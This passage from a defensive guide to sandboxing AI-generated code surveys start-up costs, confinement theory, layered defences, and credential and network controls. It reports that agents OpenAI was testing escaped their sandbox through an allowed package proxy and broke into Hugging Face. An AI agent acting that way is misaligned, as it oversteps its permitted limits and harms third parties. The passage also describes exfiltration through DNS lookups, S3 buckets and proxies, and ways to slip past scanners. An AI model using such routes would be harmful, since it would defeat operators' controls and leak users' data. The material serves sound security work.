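| Firecracker, starting Linux from scratch | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | not measured separately |

Nanvix is a competing design, so its developers had a reason to make the others look slow. They tested 2025 versions of gVisor and Firecracker, and the start-up times they measured include setting up a network connection, which the shop's program doesn't need. gVisor's start-up times also varied widely, and the slowest 1% took about 1.2 seconds or more.

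The round-trip times give a rough idea of how much the extra layers slow a running program. gVisor took about three times as long as an ordinary process, and Firecracker twice as long. Each request involves several system calls and, in Firecracker, a virtual network card, so these ratios don't measure the overhead of a single call. A program that mostly calculates makes few system calls and should slow down much less. Memory use can also slow gVisor, which *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) attributes to translating every memory address twice, from the program to the Sentry and then from the Sentry to the host. Firecracker takes time to set up the guest's memory at the start, then runs steadily.

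A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's memory, taken after it has started. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that restoring a snapshot is the main remedy for slow starts in microVMs, because each new machine needs its own virtual processors, disk and network card, which the host can't create by copying a running process. Snapshots also save memory. When the Nanvix team replayed a record of real cloud traffic at about 43 requests a second, Firecracker used up to 2,211 MiB when it started Linux each time and 382 MiB with snapshots. gVisor used only 151 MiB, but this figure isn't comparable because gVisor could handle only about nine requests a second.

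For data analysis in Python, loading the libraries can take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting a gVisor sandbox and importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even with the libraries already compiled. Restoring a snapshot with the library in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

Putting every library into one snapshot would make it slow to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the time before a program can run is roughly

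T = 0.32 + 0.0031·m + u

where T is in seconds, m is the size in megabytes of the libraries in the snapshot, and u is the time needed to import any that are missing. A 32 MB snapshot with NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn and Matplotlib takes about 0.42 seconds to restore. The shop's original program needs none of these, so a nearly empty snapshot would save it a tenth of a second. A program that used pandas would be better off with the larger one.

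Readie keeps a small set of snapshots and picks the one with the lowest T for each program. With 33 snapshots, the average preparation time was 0.8 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for a single large image that contained nearly all the libraries but had to import them each time. On programs from a different source, which needed more unusual libraries, the average was 1.9 seconds. How much time this saves on a whole task depends on how long the code runs. Across three sets of data-analysis tasks for agents, total running time fell from 4.40 to 3.35 hours.

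Snapshots create security problems of their own. According to *Nanvix*, a snapshot that several customers share must not contain anything that one customer's code has influenced. A restored machine also has to refresh its source of random numbers, or two copies could generate the same encryption key.

Most of a microVM's startup time comes from Linux rather than the hardware boundary. Nanvix replaces the guest's Linux with a very small kernel. In its simplest form, a microVM running Nanvix started, ran a test program and stopped in about 3.6 milliseconds. The developers suggest it for generated code that only needs to read input and print output, so it would suit the shop if the shop's tool passed in the contents of the sales file. But Nanvix is still an early prototype, limited to one processor core and 32-bit code, and compiled programs have to be rebuilt for it.

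## Permitted network routes, credentials and combined layers

Code can do harm without escaping from its sandbox. Suppose the shop runs a generated program in a microVM, with an internet connection for looking up exchange rates and a password for the customer database. If a customer's comment has influenced the program, the program can use the password to read the customer records and the connection to send them out. It doesn't need a flaw in the kernel or the virtual machine monitor, because the shop gave it both the password and the connection.

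### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use somebody else's program without the program passing the customer's data to its owner. He assumed the customer could stop the program from reading anything else, so the remaining danger was that it would leak the data it had to receive. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which produces wrong answers. In the shop's case, the generated program is the one to confine, and the attacker who wrote the comment takes the place of its owner.

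Lampson sorted the ways to leak data into three groups:

- A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file.
- A legitimate channel carries something that the program has to send. His example was the bill for using the program, which the owner must see and which could contain hidden information.
- A covert channel is something that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine.

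Storage can be hard to recognise. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. On these systems, a confined program that may only read the file can still send a bit by opening it or leaving it closed, because an outside program can test whether the file is free.

Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. He considered this impractical and proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which a confined program may call another only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. Under another rule, masking, the customer determines what the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. The program must also keep no memory between calls, or it could save the customer's data until its owner uses the program.

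The shop can apply masking to the exchange rates. Its tool requests the same list of rates every time and passes it to the program, so the program cannot influence the request and needs no network connection.

If masking isn't possible, the customer can limit how much information a channel carries. Suppose the tool accepts only an amount between 0.00 and 99,999,999.99 as the program's output. There are 10¹⁰ such amounts, so one output can carry at most

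log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits

That is enough for one ten-digit phone number, but not for a customer list. It matters only if the attacker can see the total. A tool that emails any text to a list of people would let a program send much more.

Covert channels are harder to close efficiently. Portland State University (2007) quotes a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel imposed an "unreasonable performance penalty". Like Spectre, covert channels matter less to the shop than to a company that runs many customers' programs on one server.

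### AgentCore's sandbox mode

The code interpreter in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore runs generated programs in Firecracker microVMs. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode gives programs full internet access, and VPC mode connects them to a virtual private cloud, which is a private network the customer configures. Sandbox mode needs very little configuration, and Amazon's documentation originally described it as "complete isolation with no external access".

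In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust (2026) reported that programs in sandbox mode could still query the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into numerical addresses. These queries can reach a server run by an attacker, and the replies return to the sandbox. BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could use this exchange to send commands to the interpreter and copy files out, even though ordinary connections failed as intended. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently reached the same conclusion.

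A name lookup is rather like the bill in Lampson's terms, because the program has a legitimate reason to send it but also chooses its contents. The demonstrations didn't have to break out of Firecracker, and a stronger barrier between the kernels wouldn't have stopped them.

#### The role's permissions

How much an attacker could take depended on the interpreter's role, the set of permissions it had in Amazon's cloud. BeyondTrust found that the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every file in the account's S3 storage, had full access to its DynamoDB databases, and could fetch every password in its secrets manager. If the shop had used this role and kept its payroll in S3, a program meant to read one sales file could have read the payroll too.

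Customers could also accidentally choose a role with too many permissions. According to BeyondTrust, a role made for one part of AgentCore also worked for the others, although they need different permissions. For example, the part that connects agents to outside services may need to fetch passwords, but the code interpreter doesn't. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* had already shown that malicious code in the interpreter could obtain the role's credentials even in sandbox mode.

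A narrower role would have left the channel open but limited what could leave through it. A program can send any data it can read to any outsider it can reach. Lookups let this program reach more outsiders, and the default role let it read more data. The shop can protect the payroll by denying the program access to it, even if the shop has overlooked an outsider the program can reach.

#### Amazon's response

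BeyondTrust reported the problem to Amazon on 1 September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. In December it decided to change the documentation instead. Amazon maintained that the service worked as intended, since programs in sandbox mode needed name lookups to use S3. The revised documentation described "limited external network access". Amazon recommended VPC mode to customers who needed complete isolation and also pointed them to its DNS firewall, which filters lookups.

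The explanation about S3 was true, but programs can use S3 without being able to look up every name on the internet. Amazon restricted the lookups after all in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its report. BeyondTrust says data can no longer leave this way.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested all three modes on 26 April. Sandbox mode no longer resolved outside names. VPC mode, which Amazon had recommended as the safer choice, still did, even though his private network had no internet connection, because Amazon's own name server looked up the names on the network's behalf. After he added the DNS firewall, the same test could resolve Amazon's names but not outside ones. This was one person's test in one region, but he changed only the firewall between the two runs, so the result is fairly convincing. According to AWS, the firewall doesn't filter lookups that a program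 sends directly to another name server, and customers need a separate network firewall for those.

Restricting lookups did not block access to S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that programs in sandbox mode could read and write anyone's storage buckets, including an attacker's, and that this could work even if the interpreter had no role. Sonrai Security doesn't call this a vulnerability, because S3 access is a documented feature and Amazon can't know which buckets each customer needs. In May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* still listed S3 access as part of sandbox mode.

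Gebala considered the repaired sandbox mode acceptable for many programs that handle untrusted input because he thought a narrow role would prevent leaks through S3. Sonrai Security's test shows that it wouldn't, since an outsider can open a bucket to a program with no role. A customer with confidential data therefore still needs VPC mode, with both a DNS firewall and a rule that lists the permitted buckets.

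### The reach of an allowed destination

A rule that allows S3 limits a program to servers run by Amazon, but it does not control who can read the data the program uploads there. The same is true of any site that accepts public uploads, whether of code, documents or packages, so a sandboxed program can use such a site as a storage channel.

A destination can also pass requests on. A package proxy, for example, downloads libraries from the internet for machines that have no internet access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that people usually judge such an entry on an allowlist by what data could leave through it, and forget that the proxy is itself a program with flaws and its own connections. Code that takes over the proxy can use those connections:

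```text
sandbox → package proxy → the internet
```

The condition for name restriction, R(S) ∩ F = ∅, also applies to a network allowlist. S is now the set of destinations on the list, and the condition requires that nothing forbidden be reachable from any of them.

Attackers may not need to take over the proxy. If it fetches any address a caller names, it is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, agents it was testing escaped their sandbox through an allowed package proxy and then broke into Hugging Face.

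Lampson's transitivity rule already covered this case, and GitLab's advice amounts to confining the proxy. The proxy's owner should let it contact only the package sites it serves, which removes most of the proxy's outbound access. The proxy should also refuse requests that a machine installing packages never makes, such as those for changing settings or renewing access tokens. Normal traffic consists of short connections and small downloads, so long connections and bulk uploads should trigger an alert. GitLab also recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

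Even a well-confined proxy receives package names that the program chose, so a little information can get out. The shop can avoid this by installing the libraries itself and giving the program no proxy.

### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, is about coding agents on programmers' own machines. The company's red team calls three controls mandatory:

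- block network connections except to destinations known to be good;
- block writes to files outside the agent's workspace;
- block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

NVIDIA recommends refusing all network traffic by default. A proxy or firewall then permits a short list of destinations, and the agent has to ask the user about any other. A company can add a blocklist that its employees can't override. NVIDIA also recommends limiting name lookups to trusted name servers, although Gebala's test shows that the trusted server has to filter the names as well.

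Blocking writes outside the workspace protects files that the user's own programs will later run or use as configuration, such as the shell's startup file. Codex keeps `.git` read-only for the same reason.

The rule on configuration files also covers those in the workspace, because agents keep some of their settings there. A settings file can name commands for the agent to run, often outside the sandbox, when a certain event occurs. It can also list permitted and forbidden commands. NVIDIA therefore wants to stop agents from changing these files even with the user's approval, so that users have to edit them by hand. PandasAI made a smaller version of the same mistake by leaving its list of permitted attributes editable.

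NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, a separate kernel, limits on reading files outside the workspace, and keeping passwords away from the agent. The separate kernel is optional, despite the many flaws found in shared kernels, because NVIDIA based the list on its red team's experience of the most serious attacks that prompt injection makes possible. A program doesn't need a kernel flaw to do harm if it can connect to an attacker's server or rewrite the shell's start-up file.

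The ranking relies heavily on the network controls, though. If no data can leave, a program that reads a password can't do much with it. But a gap in those controls can go unnoticed, as AgentCore shows, and most coding agents need access to at least a few network destinations. For the shop, limits on reading and on passwords also belong in the mandatory group, because its program needs only one file and no password, so the limits would hardly interfere with it.

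### Credentials outside the sandbox

Some tasks need a credential. Suppose the manager asks how many customers placed a second order, and the answer is in a password-protected database. The simplest arrangement is to put the password in an environment variable. Any program in the sandbox can then read it, and if it leaks, an attacker can use it from anywhere until somebody changes it.

A credential that expires after a few minutes limits this, but Infisical, which sells software for managing such secrets, points out that an attacker can still steal it. If the database delivers 10 MB a second, the attacker could copy 9 GB in 15 minutes.

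It is better to keep the credential outside the sandbox. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy on the host that intercepts each outgoing web request and adds the credential for that service. The program receives only a placeholder, which is useless to anyone who steals it. Docker also offers a setting that passes the real credential into the sandbox, but warns that this reduces isolation.

The program can still misuse the service through the proxy. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* notes that prompt injection can make an agent attempt a call it shouldn't, even if the agent never held a secret it could leak. DataRobot relies on scope and policy to catch those calls. The shop's credential should therefore allow only reads of the orders table, so that a request to delete the orders fails. Expiry is still useful in case the proxy itself leaks the credential.

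### A scanner in front of a sandbox

A scanner is useful even with a good sandbox because it catches mistakes early and helps if somebody has misconfigured the sandbox. NVIDIA thinks that operating system restrictions should make command blocklists redundant, but that the lists may still be useful against such misconfiguration. If the shop's launcher left the network open by accident, a scanner that rejects `socket` would stop programs that use it openly.

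How much protection the combination gives depends on whether the layers fail on the same programs:

P(both fail) = P(scanner misses) · P(sandbox fails, given that the scanner missed)

Take 10,000 harmful programs, and suppose that the scanner misses 5% of them and the sandbox fails to contain 2%. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through both is

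0.05 · 0.02 = 0.001

or 10 programs.

Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 exploit one flaw that defeats both layers, and keep the overall failure rates the same. The scanner misses another 400 of the remaining 9,900, and the sandbox fails on another 100. If those other failures are independent, about

100 + 400 · 100 / 9,900 ≈ 104

programs get through, ten times as many as before. Anyone who tested the layers separately would still measure 5% and 2%. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 200, so only a test of both layers together can settle it.

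An attacker who can study the layers separately also needs fewer attempts. Suppose each new attempt has a 5% chance of passing the scanner and an independent 2% chance of defeating the sandbox. An attacker who must do both at once, and learns only whether the whole attack worked, needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can work on the scanner alone needs an average of 20 attempts to find a disguise that passes, and can then reuse it while making another 50 attempts to defeat the sandbox, for a total of 70. Open-source scanners and detailed error messages make it easier to work on the scanner alone, as they do when it is the only defence.

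#### Layers that fail together

Two mechanisms are likely to fail together if they depend on the same information, the same code or the same person.

| Layers | What they share | What defeats them together |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and restricted interpreter | Both judge a program by names | A route to a function that doesn't use the forbidden name |
| Kernel namespaces, seccomp and Landlock | The host's kernel | A bug in a permitted system call |
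| Container and its AppArmor rules | runc, which sets up both | A flaw that makes runc write the label to the wrong file |
| MicroVM and a container inside it | The routes and credentials that the host supplies | Data sent to an allowed destination |
| Prompts about files and prompts about the network | The user who answers them | A habit of approving everything |

PraisonAI's three layers all restricted names, so they belong in the first row. A scanner and an empty network namespace share far fewer weaknesses. A program can hide the word `socket` from the scanner by assembling it from pieces, but this doesn't create a route out of the namespace. Both would still fail if they took their list of allowed destinations from the same file and that file was wrong.

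OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a useful design rule: compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself open the way to the internet or to other internal networks. A package proxy with unrestricted internet access breaks this rule. A proxy behind a separate firewall that allows access to only a few package sites follows it, provided that code that takes over the proxy can't change the firewall.

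The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy is a scoring scheme meant to make such combinations comparable. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, the taxonomy divides a sandbox's defences into seven layers, including files, network and credentials. It scores each layer from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, when the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox, such as a credential held by an outside proxy. A combination of products gets the best score among them at each layer.

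The scores are a reasonable way to find a missing layer, but taking the best score in each layer leaves out failures that the layers share. By the arithmetic above, these can matter more than the individual rates. According to the article, the scheme's developers also inferred nearly all of the scores from documentation. A score for AgentCore's sandbox mode based on its original documentation would have been too high.

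#### False confidence

People may take more risks because they believe a weak layer protects them. Suppose the shop adds a scanner that stops 95% of harmful programs, and the manager, reassured, gives generated programs the database password. If a successful attack now does 50 times as much damage, the expected damage rises to

0.05 · 50 = 2.5

times what it was without the scanner. The scanner reduces the expected damage only if the manager's reaction makes each success less than 20 times worse.

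There is some evidence that people react this way. Unit 42 reports that users who trusted the "sandbox" label on AgentCore often gave the interpreter powerful roles they would never have given it in public mode, but it doesn't say how many users did so or how it knows. AgentCore's sandbox was a fairly strong layer that had an exaggerated label, so the problem isn't confined to scanners, and leaving out the weak layers wouldn't solve it.

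Developers should decide what a program may reach as if the scanner didn't exist. If they do, adding a scanner can't increase the damage a program can do, and the scanner's main drawbacks are upkeep and false alarms. They should also describe the scanner to users as a way to catch mistakes, which is the strongest claim Saltzer and Schroeder would have accepted.

This rule is easy to break without noticing, because a scanner that catches most bad programs also hides gaps in the sandbox behind it. The shop should therefore run SandboxEval with the scanner off. It should also try to look up an outside hostname and to upload a file to each allowlisted destination, and all these attempts should fail.
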